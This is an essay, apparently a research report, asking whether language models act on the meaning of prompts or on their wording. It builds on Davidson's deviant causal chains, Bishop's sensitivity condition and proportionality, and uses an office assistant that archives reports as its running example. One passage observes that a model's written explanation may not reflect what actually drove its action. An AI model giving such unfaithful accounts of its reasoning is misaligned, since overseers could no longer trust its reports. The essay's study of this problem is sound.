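# Do language models respond to content or to surface form?

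## What it means to respond to content rather than wording

A large language model is a computer program, trained on enormous amounts of writing, that takes in text (the prompt) and produces more text. Many companies now connect these models to office software, so that some of what a model writes works as a command, such as to move a file or send a message. The model often does exactly what its instructions call for, but that doesn't show whether it does so because of what the instructions mean or only because of how they are worded. Philosophers asked a similar question about people long before language models existed, and researchers now study it in models by experiment.

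Suppose a language model working as an office assistant receives a prompt stating that the company wants its old reports kept, and it moves them into the archive. There are two possible explanations. The assistant may have archived the reports because the prompt said the company wanted them kept, in which case a prompt with the opposite message would have led it to do something else. Or the word "kept" alone may have triggered the archiving, because it often appeared near commands to store things in the training text. The archive looks the same in both cases. But if a later prompt says that the old reports need not be kept, an assistant responding only to the word will archive them anyway.

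### The causal theory of action and Davidson's climber

The causal theory of action is an account of what separates the things people do from the things that merely happen to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* treats it as the standard theory. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, summarizes it as the view that an activity is an intentional action if and only if mental states that make sense of the activity explain it and cause it in the right way.

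Much of the theory goes back to a 1963 essay in Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), which divides a reason for acting into two parts. One is a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, such as wanting to lose weight. The other is a belief that a given action is of that kind, such as thinking that exercise will lead to weight loss. A person may have both and still exercise for a different reason, such as wanting company. According to Davidson, the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. The same distinction applies to the assistant. It had an instruction to keep the reports and it archived them, but this doesn't yet show that it archived them because of the instruction.

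A want and a belief can cause a movement without making it intentional, as Davidson himself showed ten years later with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His want and belief caused the very movement they gave him reason to make, but he did not choose to let go or do it intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, which occurs when a mental state causes the behaviour it gives someone reason to perform, but in a way that keeps the behaviour from being an intentional action.

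Davidson paired the climber with an example from Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the climber's case is much worse for the theory. The gunman at least pulled the trigger on purpose, but nothing the climber's hands did was intentional under any description, so he performed no action at all. Davidson despaired of spelling out what "the right way" is. Others have tried, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, they traced the problem to a lack of sensitivity, meaning that a different state of mind would not have produced a correspondingly different movement.

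Schlosser's *Bending it Like Beckham* describes hard cases like the climber's as a chain with three links. A mental state gives the agent a reason for some action; that state causes an intermediate state, typically severe nervousness; and the intermediate state causes the movement. Schlosser's diagnosis is that the first state causes the movement, but not in virtue of its content. An assistant that archives at the sight of a word fits this pattern. Its prompt calls for archiving, but a single word in the prompt triggers the archiving, so the assistant does what the prompt calls for only by coincidence.

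The climber's case is only partly parallel to the assistant's, because the content of his wish has some effect. A wish for a cup of tea would not have unnerved him. But the details of the wish did not shape what he did. If he had wished instead to cut the rope with his knife, the same fright could have loosened his fingers while the knife stayed in his belt. In the assistant that reacts to "kept", the meaning of the sentence has no effect at any stage.

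A larger difference is that the climber certainly has wants and beliefs, while it is disputed whether an artificial system has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency reports that philosophers who ascribe mental states wherever this predicts behaviour see no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to artificial systems, while those who require the right kind of internal representation find it far from obvious that such systems have mental states. The question about the reports can be answered without settling this dispute, because the cause at issue is a sentence in a prompt, and that sentence has content whatever goes on inside the assistant.

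Common sense can identify the climber's attack of nerves as the point where things went wrong, although Keil remarks that nature itself draws no line between normal and deviant chains. A language model lacks even that visible point, because a trigger word works through the same arithmetic as everything else the model computes. But an experimenter can rerun the assistant repeatedly from the same starting point with one word of the prompt changed, while the climber's situation occurs only once and we can only speculate about what he would have done with a different wish.

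### Content, surface form and the way a model handles text

Content is what a sentence means or what a belief or goal represents. Surface form is the wording, format, order and language in which someone expresses that content. "The company wants its old reports kept" and a good German translation of it have the same content but different surface forms.

Either content or form can produce an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound may mean something, but its pitch and loudness break the glass, and a word with the opposite meaning would break it too if sung at the same pitch and loudness. Content matters in an example from PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation*, where someone puts a bucket over a fire because they believe the water in it has frozen. They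 would not have done so if they had believed the water was steaming hot.

Logicians use "content" differently. In logic, judgments of validity should depend on form alone, so it is an error to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines these errors, known as "content effects". Form here means logical structure, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C", which has little to do with surface form as this report uses the term.

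A language model has access to content only through surface form. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. "The company wants its old reports kept" means the same as "The firm would like to hold on to its old reports", but the two become very different strings of numbers. "The company wants none of its old reports kept" means the opposite, yet its string is nearly identical to that of the first sentence. Because a model has to work from wording, responding to content can only mean that wording affects the result through the content it carries.

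There is reason to doubt that models always respond to content rather than surface form. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) collects studies in which outputs changed with the prompt's format, the order of its examples, or the position of a piece of information, even though the task was nominally the same.

The output side brings a complication of its own. From the tokens it has received, the model computes a score for every token on its list as a candidate for the next one. A standard formula turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

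$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. The temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the program nearly always picks the highest-scoring token. Because of the random draws, runs of the same prompt can vary, and this variation is called sampling noise. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually responds. Suppose the assistant archives the reports in eight out of ten runs with the original prompt and in seven out of ten with a rewording. If the true rate were 75 per cent for both prompts, the counts from two batches of ten runs would still differ by at least one about four times in five.

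A model may give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the program always takes the top token, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post on that work, 1,000 identical requests to one large model yielded 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The outputs differ because computers make small rounding errors when they add long lists of numbers. These errors depend on the order of addition, which depends on how many other users' requests the machine is processing in the same batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and version of the processors. Although nothing is drawn at random, experimenters have to allow for this variation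 as they would for sampling noise. They can't attribute a change in output to a change in wording unless the change in output exceeds the variation that the unchanged prompt produces.

The assistant can also acquire a goal through training, without the goal appearing in the prompt. Developers could train it on thousands of examples in which the good response was to preserve company records, and it might then archive reports without being told to. A tester would have no instruction to reword, and would have to change the assistant's situation or retrain it instead. It would still be unclear whether the assistant responds to content or wording, because training may have produced a representation of preserving records as a goal, or a habit triggered by the word "report".

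### Invariance and dependence

A model that responds to content shows both invariance and dependence. Invariance means that the output stays the same when the wording changes but the content does not. Dependence means that the output changes appropriately when the content changes. Because sampling can produce different outputs from the same prompt, both properties are best defined in terms of probabilities. If $f(x)$ is the probability distribution over the assistant's possible responses to prompt $x$, invariance requires $f(x) = f(x')$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ have the same content. Dependence requires that when $x$ calls for one response and $y$ for another, changing the prompt from $x$ to $y$ shifts probability from the first response to the second.

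Other papers reach the first half from different starting points. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to confidence, arguing that a system whose beliefs are about the world must be equally confident in an answer however the question is phrased, and that a system whose confidence varies with the phrasing is tracking features that are not part of the question's meaning. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) extends the idea from phrasing to the whole context of a question, including its language and any persona the prompt gives the model.

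Neither half is enough on its own, as three crude assistants illustrate. The first archives the company's old reports for every prompt. The second archives them if the prompt contains the word "kept" and otherwise does nothing. The third archives them if the prompt is exactly "The company wants its old reports kept" and otherwise deletes them.

| Prompt | Fitting response | Always archives | Reacts to "kept" | Reacts to the exact sentence |
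|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants its old reports kept. | archive | archives | archives | archives |
| The firm would like to hold on to its old reports. | archive | archives | does nothing | deletes |
| The company wants its old reports deleted. | delete | archives | does nothing | deletes |
| The company wants none of its old reports kept. | delete | archives | archives | deletes |

All three assistants do the right thing on the original prompt, so a single success is poor evidence that a model responds to content. The assistant that always archives would get a perfect score on a test that only paraphrased the prompt, because rewording never changes what it does. But it would also archive if told to delete, so its consistency doesn't depend on the prompt's content.

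The assistant that reacts to the exact sentence has the opposite profile, because any change of wording affects it. When either of the table's two changes of content is made to the original prompt, its behaviour changes as it should, so a tester who tried only those changes would conclude that it depends on content. But if a manager writes "firm" instead of "company", the reports are lost. The assistant that reacts to "kept" fails with both changes of content and changes of wording. Even so, it might run for years without a mistake in an office where people always used that word for keeping things and never put "none" in front of it.

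That last possibility is familiar in the theory of causation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of wax melting near a fire. Fires give off smoke as well as heat, so it can be true that the wax would not have melted without smoke, even though the heat melted it. Similarly, the word "kept" and a wish to keep something occur together in ordinary prompts, so an assistant that follows the word behaves the same as one that follows the wish. Telling them apart requires one prompt that expresses the wish without the word and another that uses the word without the wish. The second and fourth rows of the table do this.

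The assistant's explanation of why it archived the reports may not reflect what it actually responded to. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be revealing. *Against All Likelihood* gives the example of a model that cannot identify a bird in a picture, writes that it sees water in the background, and concludes that the bird is a waterbird. The paper adds that the written reasoning must be faithful to the process that produced the answer. An assistant that reacts to the word "kept" could still write that it archived the reports because the company wanted to keep them, since people often write such sentences after archiving something.

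Four prompts are also not enough to establish whether a model responds to content or wording. A program could get every row of the table right by archiving the reports when the prompt exactly matches one of the first two sentences and deleting them otherwise. That program would delete the reports if the same manager wrote "please hang on to the old reports".

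## The sensitivity condition in the theory of action

Philosophers of action arrived at the idea of dependence while trying to repair the causal theory. They needed a principled reason to deny that Davidson's climber acted intentionally when his want and belief frightened him into dropping his companion. Christopher Peacocke offered one in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), and John Bishop developed it in *Natural Agency* (1989). Both require that a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. Magill's *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy* contrasts this approach with theories that look for a special mental cause, such as an act of will, which leaves no room for fright to intervene.

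### Differential explanation

Peacocke called the relation he wanted differential explanation, in which a law links a range of possible causes to a range of possible effects, and the particular cause determines which effect occurs. An ordinary causal explanation requires only that one thing bring about another.

A steel rod that expands in the heat is a simple example. Its growth follows the law

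$$\Delta L = \alpha L\,\Delta T$$

where $L$ is the length of the rod, $\Delta T$ is the rise in temperature and $\alpha$ is a constant for steel, about 0.000012 per degree Celsius. If a one-metre rod warms by 50 degrees, it grows by about 0.6 millimetres. Half the rise would have produced half the growth, so the amount of warming explains the amount of growth. A fire alarm that rings at 60 degrees is different. Heat causes the ringing, but the alarm rings just as loudly at 90 degrees as at 70. That the room reached 70 degrees rather than 90 explains nothing about the sound.

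In an action, the content of the intention corresponds to the temperature, and the kind of movement to the growth. When a climber's nerves are working normally, an intention to open the left hand opens the left hand, and an intention to tighten the grip tightens it. Fright works more like the alarm. Once a thought is frightening enough, the grip fails, whichever hand the climber meant to open. A single link of this kind makes the whole chain fail the sensitivity condition, because once two different intentions have led to the same fright, nothing later in the chain can restore the difference between them.

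Bishop, as quoted by Keil, states the requirement as a counterfactual: "had the agent's intention differed in content, the resulting behavior would have differed correspondingly". The word "correspondingly" matters because behaviour can vary with the content of a thought without matching it. Suppose a climber's grip fails whenever he thinks of letting go, and his leg twitches whenever he thinks of climbing higher. His behaviour varies with what he thinks, but the twitch does not match the thought of climbing.

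Bishop also asks for a "suitable pattern" of dependence. This leaves open which other intentions count. Nobody's movements would match every intention they might form. If the climber had intended to leap to the summit, he would have failed, but that doesn't show that he let go of the rope by accident.

### The neurophysiologist who copies intentions

Peacocke himself described a case in which sensitivity isn't enough. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from the patient's brain and decides to stimulate the nerves that will produce the intended movements. If the patient intends to raise an arm, the arm goes up, and if the patient intends to kick, the leg kicks. The movements follow the content of the intentions perfectly. Yet Peacocke denied that the patient acts, because people must originate their own actions. He therefore added that the chain from intention to movement must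 not run through another person's intentions.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this ban is arbitrary, using an example of Bishop's. A helper deliberately holds together two wires that connect a patient's nerves, so the chain again runs through another person's intentional action. But the patient still seems to move his own arm, and the helper only does what a piece of nerve would do.

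Bishop explains the difference by saying that the neurophysiologist takes over control and the helper does not. The neurophysiologist alone decides how the patient's body moves, even with a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. Bishop uses feedback to make this precise. Most bodily actions take time, and people adjust them as they go by sensing what their limbs are doing. When the helper holds the wires, the sensory signals return to the patient's brain. In Peacocke's case, if anyone monitors the movement, it is the neurophysiologist.

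Bishop built this into a full definition of a basic intentional action, which a person performs directly rather than by doing something else. The person must intend to do it, and the intention must cause matching behaviour through a mechanism that is sensitive to the intention's content. If the mechanism uses feedback that goes to anyone's central mental processes, it must go to that person's.

*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that this still fails. The neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to the patient, just as he passes the patient's intentions on to the muscles. Both brains would then receive it, so the definition would count the movement as the patient's action even though the neurophysiologist was still producing every movement. Mirrors and fake images could also supply feedback that matches the movement only by luck. The paper mentions a 1963 experiment by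 T. I. Nielsen in which people watched someone else's hand move exactly as their own did and took it for theirs, so the visual feedback they received came from the wrong hand.

Magill describes an intervener who is even harder to exclude, one who works out how the patient's own machinery would have responded and then uses it to cause exactly the behaviour that would have occurred anyway. The patient's past training and habits have the same effect as they would have had without the intervention. Magill refused to count behaviour produced by cruder interventions as full action because it was insulated from the patient's character, and he concludes that this reason no longer applies.

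Buckareff applies Bishop's ideas to an argument about free will. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who press a button just before a man called Plum starts to deliberate. The button makes Plum's reasoning more selfish and so guarantees that he decides to commit a murder. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't free. He then argues that Plum doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person whose decisions result from earlier causes, so that person isn't free either. Buckareff replies that they do differ, because Plum's decision passes through the intentions of other agents who guarantee its outcome, so Plum does not intentionally decide anything. This doesn't happen to a person whose decisions have ordinary natural causes.

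Pereboom stipulates that Plum's mental states and actions keep the counterfactual dependencies characteristic of genuine agency. Buckareff's verdict therefore implies that those dependencies are not enough for agency. He also holds that a device that carries out its designer's intentions would undermine Plum's agency just as much, even with no second agent present, while a prosthesis that replaces damaged brain tissue and lets Plum make up his own mind would not.

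But the sensitivity condition does exclude at least one of Buckareff's cases. In it, Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist called Mary intervenes to ensure that Maria donates to some famine relief charity. If Maria had intended to give the money to an opera house instead, Mary would presumably still have steered it to famine relief. Maria's behaviour would then not have matched her intention, so the condition excludes this case without an extra clause about second agents. The condition can rule out an intervener who has a separate agenda, but it can't rule out one who faithfully copies the person's intentions.

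### Other cures for deviance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several alternatives to sensitivity and reports that none has become standard. Myles Brand and Alfred Mele appeal to proximal causation, where the mental state must cause the bodily process directly. Brand allows no causal gap between the two in which fright could arise. Keil objects that ordinary intentional actions have such gaps too, so Brand would have to say what must not happen in them. Magill reports that Bishop objected to a similar proposal by Dorothy Mitchell on the ground that even an intention that accompanies a movement might, at the last minute, cause the person to make that movement involuntarily.

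Mele avoids the problem by imagining agents whose motor system shuts down whenever anything interferes with normal guidance. A fright could not make such a climber drop anyone, because his hands would receive no signal. Mele leaves open whether humans are built this way.

Markus Schlosser (2007) requires an intention to cause the movement in virtue of its content, which he thinks the climber's intention fails to do. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) examines his argument that nervousness has no content, so nothing it causes can happen in virtue of content. Torbjörn Tännsjö replied that ordinary actions also have parts that nobody represents. A footballer who kicks a ball, for example, makes many small leg movements that just happen. Di Nucci thinks Schlosser could accept this and say that only the kick is intentional. But Di Nucci rejects Schlosser's assumption that an intermediate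 state without content prevents the intention's content from having its effect. Schlosser treats this assumption as trivial and gives no argument for it.

Di Nucci has a point, because every intentional movement depends on impulses in motor nerves, which have no obvious content either. Sensitivity can explain why these impulses don't stop a movement from being intentional. A different intention produces different impulses, so the movement still depends on what the person intended, which it doesn't when fright intervenes. Causation in virtue of content may therefore need something like Peacocke's condition to separate intermediate states that are compatible with intentional action from those that aren't.

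Wu, in *Experts and Deviants*, thinks attention is the missing ingredient. At any moment a person perceives many things and could respond to each in many ways. An intention settles which response goes with which object by directing attention. Wu illustrates this with an experiment by Alfred Yarbus, who recorded people's eye movements as they looked at the same painting with different tasks, and found that their gaze changed to suit the task. Their eyes lingered on the figures when he asked them to remember the clothes, and on the faces when he asked how long a man in the picture had been away.

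Wu argues that in the standard deviant cases, intention no longer directs attention in this way. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew's plan to murder his uncle so unnerves him that he drives too fast and accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew never picked out the pedestrian as his target. The climber is harder to explain this way, because it doesn't matter what he looks at. Wu suggests that letting go of a rope on purpose requires a kind of unconscious attention to the state of one's own hand, but admits that many will find this controversial. The proposal is more compatible with the sensitivity condition than it may seem, since it describes a mechanism by which a change in an intention's content could change what a person does.

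Di Nucci would give up the causal analysis and start from control. He borrows the idea of guidance from Harry Frankfurt, whose example is a driver coasting downhill. The driver may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, yet he guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber has no such control over his grip. Di Nucci also argues that events can match an agent's plan without the agent controlling them. If Ian fires at Jen and an invisible superhero takes hold of the bullet and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go, everything happens as Ian planned, but Ian did not kill her.

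Causal theorists can object that this assumes what they wanted to explain. Keil, following Bishop, says that a causal analysis must not rely on an unexplained notion of control. Di Nucci accepts that guidance needs further development and suggests explaining it through dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. Guidance, like sensitivity, would then depend on what would have happened in other circumstances, but what varies would be the obstacles that a movement meets rather than the content of the intention.

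Keil doubts that any cure can save the causal theory's definition. Hardly anything happens exactly as people plan it, because plans leave most details open. He compares plans to novels. If Flaubert doesn't say whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her shoulder, there is no fact of the matter, whereas every real shoulder either has one or doesn't. Actual events are specific where a plan is not, so they can fulfil the plan in ways the planner would disown. Nobody could list all of these ways in advance. Keil agrees with Davidson that a complete list would amount to a strict law connecting mind and behaviour, and that no such laws exist. In his view, we can identify a deviant chain only afterwards, when the agent can say, "I didn't mean to do it like that."

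Keil sets the sensitivity condition aside without trying to refute it, because it goes beyond the plain causal relations between events that Davidson's theory allows and because applying it takes knowledge that agents don't have when they deliberate. These are reasons for keeping the condition out of Davidson's definition, but they don't prevent an observer, such as an experimenter who varies a language model's prompt, from applying it to another's behaviour.

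### How content can be a cause

A system can be sensitive to content only if content can affect its behaviour. An intention exists in a brain as a pattern of nerve activity, and a request reaches a language model as a string of tokens. Philosophers call the physical thing that carries a content its vehicle. If the vehicle is enough to produce the behaviour, the content may seem to have no effect. In Dretske's example, a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word, but the word's meaning plays no part in breaking it.

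Jaegwon Kim expressed this worry in his exclusion principle. Under this principle, if a physical property is sufficient for an effect, no further property that rests on it can also cause that effect. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, test the principle on research by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in monkeys' brains as the monkeys reached for one of eight targets. A computer program predicted the target from these recordings with 67.5 per cent accuracy. The average firing rate of the neurons reflected a monkey's intention, and many different patterns of individual firings can produce the same average. The exclusion principle implies that the particular pattern, not the intention, caused the monkey to reach.

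Stephen Yablo uses the example of a pigeon to argue that a property can be sufficient for an effect without being its cause. A trainer has taught the pigeon to peck at red things and nothing else, and it pecks at a crimson target. The crimson colour was sufficient for the peck, but calling it the cause wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a scarlet target. Yablo therefore requires causes to be proportional to their effects, which means specific enough to produce them but no more specific than necessary. The target's redness meets this requirement, but its crimson colour is too specific.

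List and Menzies turn proportionality into a pair of conditionals. A property $F$ makes a difference to an effect $G$ if and only if

$$F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} G \quad\text{and}\quad \neg F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg G$$

In words, if $F$ were present then $G$ would be present, and if $F$ were absent then $G$ would be absent. On David Lewis's standard account of such conditionals, the first is automatically true whenever $F$ and $G$ both actually occur. List and Menzies change the account so that the first conditional also depends on other situations very similar to the actual one, and can therefore be false even when $F$ and $G$ both occur.

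Their example is a drug that cures any patient who takes at least 150 milligrams. A patient has taken exactly 150 milligrams and recovered.

| Proposed cause of the recovery | Does everyone who fits the description recover? | Does everyone who doesn't fit it stay ill? |
|---|---|---|
| A dose above 50 mg | No, 100 mg is too little | Yes |
| A dose of at least 150 mg | Yes | Yes |
| A dose of exactly 150 mg | Yes | No, 200 mg also works |

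The same conditionals yield invariance and dependence when we apply them to the office assistant. Let $F$ mean that the prompt expresses a wish to keep the reports, in whatever words, and let $G$ mean that the assistant archives them. The left-hand conditional requires the assistant to archive the reports under every relevant rewording, which is invariance. The right-hand one requires it not to archive them when the prompt expresses no such wish, which is part of dependence. If the assistant satisfies both conditionals, its exact prompt is too specific to be the proportional cause, like "exactly 150 mg", and "the prompt mentions reports" is too general, like "above 50 mg".

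In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit separates the two halves similarly. He says a property "programs for" an effect if any physical state that realised the property would have brought about the effect. The property makes a difference if it programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence.

However, a single pair of conditionals captures only part of dependence. It requires the assistant to stop archiving when the wish is absent, but it does not require the assistant to do what the new prompt calls for, such as deleting the reports. To capture that, we need a pair for each content and its fitting response. In the monkeys' case, that means eight pairs, one for each target. Together, the pairs give the function Peacocke asked for, from what an agent intends to what it does.

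List and Menzies call a causal relation realisation-insensitive if the effect would still have occurred had a somewhat different physical state realised the cause. A monkey's intention to reach for a target causes the reach in this way if other firing patterns that realise the same intention would have led to the same reach. They argue that the exclusion principle then works in reverse, because the intention, rather than the particular firing pattern, makes the difference to the reach.

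Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* uses an example close to the climber's to show that an intention can also have effects that depend on its vehicle. Someone intends to dial a phone number, and the intention causes both the dialling and a shaking hand. Had a different neural pattern realised the same intention, the person would still have dialled the number, but their hand would not have shaken. The intention can satisfy both of List and Menzies's conditionals for both effects, provided that the most similar situations all contain the same neural pattern. Likewise, the assistant that reacts to "kept" satisfies both conditionals only as long as nobody words the wish differently.

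Weslake also criticises how List and Menzies choose the situations to compare. When they claim that crimson makes no difference, they assume that the target would otherwise have been another shade of red. But the story leaves out how the target came to be crimson, and Weslake argues that our judgement about the pigeon stays the same even if the only alternative was some other colour, such as blue. A better version of their idea would consider all the relevant ways a property could have been present or absent. This version also suits experiments better, because the tester doesn't have to guess what the manager would otherwise have written.

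But Weslake thinks the vehicle can be a cause too. On his view, both crimson and red can be causes of the peck, and "because it was red" is the better explanation. Content could then be a cause of what a language model does even though the tokens are also causes.

### Deviance as a failure of proportionality

McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, uses proportionality to diagnose the climber's case. The thought of deliberately harming someone unnerved the climber, and thoughts of harm that had nothing to do with ropes would have unnerved him too, so the detail about loosening his hold was not part of the proportional cause of his nervousness. But that detail makes his thought match his movement, so the match is a fluke.

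McDonnell finds the same fault in Peacocke's example about perception. A man who has taken a hallucinogen stands among redwoods, and their scent causes a vision of redwoods that happens to match the scene in front of him. Many other arrangements of trees, or even a synthetic scent, would have produced the same vision. The trees cause the vision, but their arrangement does not proportionally cause its details, so the man does not see the trees.

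If causes had to be proportional, many everyday statements about causes would be false. For example, hemlock would not have caused Socrates' death, since other poisons would have killed him too. McDonnell concludes that a theory of action can avoid this problem by requiring a proportional connection between intention and movement, without claiming that all causes are proportional.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality fails to favor more general explanations in the way philosophers expect. The paper criticizes James Woodward's theory, on which one thing causes another if an ideal experimental manipulation of the first would change the second. Suppose a car crashes because it takes a bend at 50 miles per hour. One explanation contrasts 50 with 20 miles per hour, and a more general one contrasts speeds above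 30 with speeds up to 30. Either change makes the difference between a crash and no crash, so Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's proportionality requirement, taken literally, gives no reason to prefer the general explanation.

Franklin-Hall thinks that requiring an explanation to cover every possibility favours causes so general that they are nearly vacuous. If the pigeon also pecks at grain, for example, the cause that covers every possibility would be "a red target, or grain, or whatever else makes it peck", which explains almost nothing.

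The objection also matters for language models. "A prompt of the kind that makes the assistant archive reports" fits both conditionals, whatever the assistant is responding to. Even a program that checks prompts against a memorised list has a proportional cause for its behaviour, namely that the prompt is on the list. We therefore can't tell from the conditionals alone which feature of a prompt is its content. A tester has to decide which prompts share a content without looking at how the model treats them, and then check whether the model's behaviour follows that grouping. Franklin-Hall similarly argues that Woodward's theory needs stricter limits on what can count as a variable.

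Even a model that passed such a test might not be acting on the content. Suppose the office assistant secretly forwarded every request to a human clerk, who read it and moved the files. The reports would end up in the right place however the manager worded the request, and would go somewhere else if the manager wanted something else. But the clerk would be acting on the request, while the software only delivered it. Like Peacocke's example of the neurophysiologist, this case shows that sensitivity is at most necessary for acting on a content. Its absence is evidence that a system is not acting on the content, unless the behaviour would have stayed the same only because someone was ready to override every other intention.

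## Which variations the condition should cover

Bishop's "suitable pattern" of dependence leaves open which altered cases count, so any test has to specify them. These cases make up the range of variation, and the verdict on an agent can depend entirely on how wide that range is.

If the condition covered every possible variation, no agent would pass. A conscientious archivist who reads "The company wants its old reports kept" puts the reports in the archive. She would not have done so if the note had been in a language she can't read, or if a colleague had swapped the labels on the boxes, but nobody concludes that she was ignoring the note. But if the condition covered only near-identical cases, the assistant that archives at the word "kept" would pass, because it still archives when the manager adds "please" or writes "files" instead of "reports". A tester who tried only those changes would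 wrongly conclude that it responds to the manager's wish.

Philosophers have faced this dilemma in theories of vision, moral responsibility, causation and skill. None of them found a sharp boundary, but their answers show what a tester has to decide.

### Width and pattern

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, asks what separates seeing from a hallucination that happens to be accurate. In one of his examples, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that, when on, give him the visual experience of a certain kind of landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, and by chance he is facing just such a landscape on a bright day. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he doesn't see the scene, because any equally bright one would have given him the same experience. The assistant responds to the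 word "kept" much as the light meter responds to brightness.

Lewis argues that whether a process counts as seeing depends on which experiences other scenes would have caused at that moment, not on how often the process produces matches. A run of accurate hallucinations could go on for a long time without being sight. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire gives its owner real sight whenever the wire touches its contact, even if that happens only once. By the same reasoning, the assistant's perfect record in an office where everyone writes "kept" doesn't show that it responds to the wish.

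Lewis requires experience to closely match the scene across a large class of alternative scenes, but not across every possible scene. A powerful laser beam would instantly blind a person with perfect eyesight, and someone under hypnosis might see a black cat in place of every Martian and see everything else normally. The class must also divide into many subclasses, and any two scenes from different subclasses must cause different experiences. Lewis adds this requirement because an experience of total darkness matches countless pitch-dark scenes, so a match over a wide range doesn't show that a person can tell one scene from another. Similarly, if every prompt in a test calls for archiving, the assistant that always archives will respond correctly to all of them without showing that it can tell one prompt from another.

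The required size of the class, number of subclasses and closeness of the match are all matters of degree. Lewis takes normal sight as the standard and expects borderline cases, such as partial blindness.

In the reports example, the subclasses are requests that call for different responses, such as archiving, deleting or sending the reports to an auditor, and each subclass contains many wordings. The assistant that reacts to "kept" fails, since it has only one response besides doing nothing. But Lewis requires only that some large class exist, so someone could collect thousands of sentences in which "kept" expresses a wish to keep something, add thousands of remarks that call for no action, and declare that this is the class. An assistant with twenty trigger words and twenty different responses would have plenty of subclasses too. For vision, the comparison with normal sight prevents this,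 because we know roughly what people can see. There is no such agreed standard for language models, so a tester should fix the class before looking at the results.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility sets one standard for recognising reasons and another for acting on them. Under their 1998 definition, quoted by Coates and Swenson (2012) in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, the process that produces a person's action must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider who knew the person's beliefs and values could understand. The process need only react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, in some possible scenario.

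The pattern matters because a single correct recognition can be a fluke. If Eric regards a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but sees no such reason in a price of $1,001 or $2,000, he hasn't grasped why $1,000 was a reason. A tester can apply this idea by telling the assistant to keep reports for five years. If it protects a three-year-old report, it should also protect a two-year-old one, but not a six-year-old one. An assistant that gets only the three-year-old report right is probably responding to something other than the rule.

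The standard for acting is much lower. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport as promised. She knew she ought to go. She would have left her flat if it had been on fire, or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars, so she meets the standard and bears some responsibility. Michael McKenna would require a reaction in more than one scenario. Coates and Swenson measure degrees of responsibility by the distance to the nearest scenario in which the person would have acted. Thomas, who broke the same promise so that he could watch a favourite film, would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy, so he is more to blame than Marcia.

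A low standard for acting makes sense for blame, because a higher one would excuse people who know what they ought to do and don't do it. It makes less sense for testing how an assistant handles the reports. An assistant could accurately summarise every request, including requests to delete, and then archive the reports in 99 runs out of 100. Its summaries follow the content of the prompt and it occasionally deletes when it should, so it could meet both of Fischer and Ravizza's standards even though its archiving has almost nothing to do with what the manager wants. A tester who cares about the archiving has to require that the action itself depend on the content of the request.

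### Background conditions and success rates

Lewis says little about which alternatives are too remote to matter. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) offers some guidance. He calls a causal claim "sensitive" if modest changes in the surrounding circumstances would make it false, and "insensitive" if it would remain true. These terms can mislead, because an assistant can be sensitive to content in Bishop's sense through a causal link that is insensitive in Woodward's.

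Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and it breaks. It would also have broken if she had thrown a little later, in a different wind or from ten feet to the right. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch, but only because of the promise, and we find it odd to say without further explanation that scratching her nose broke the bottle.

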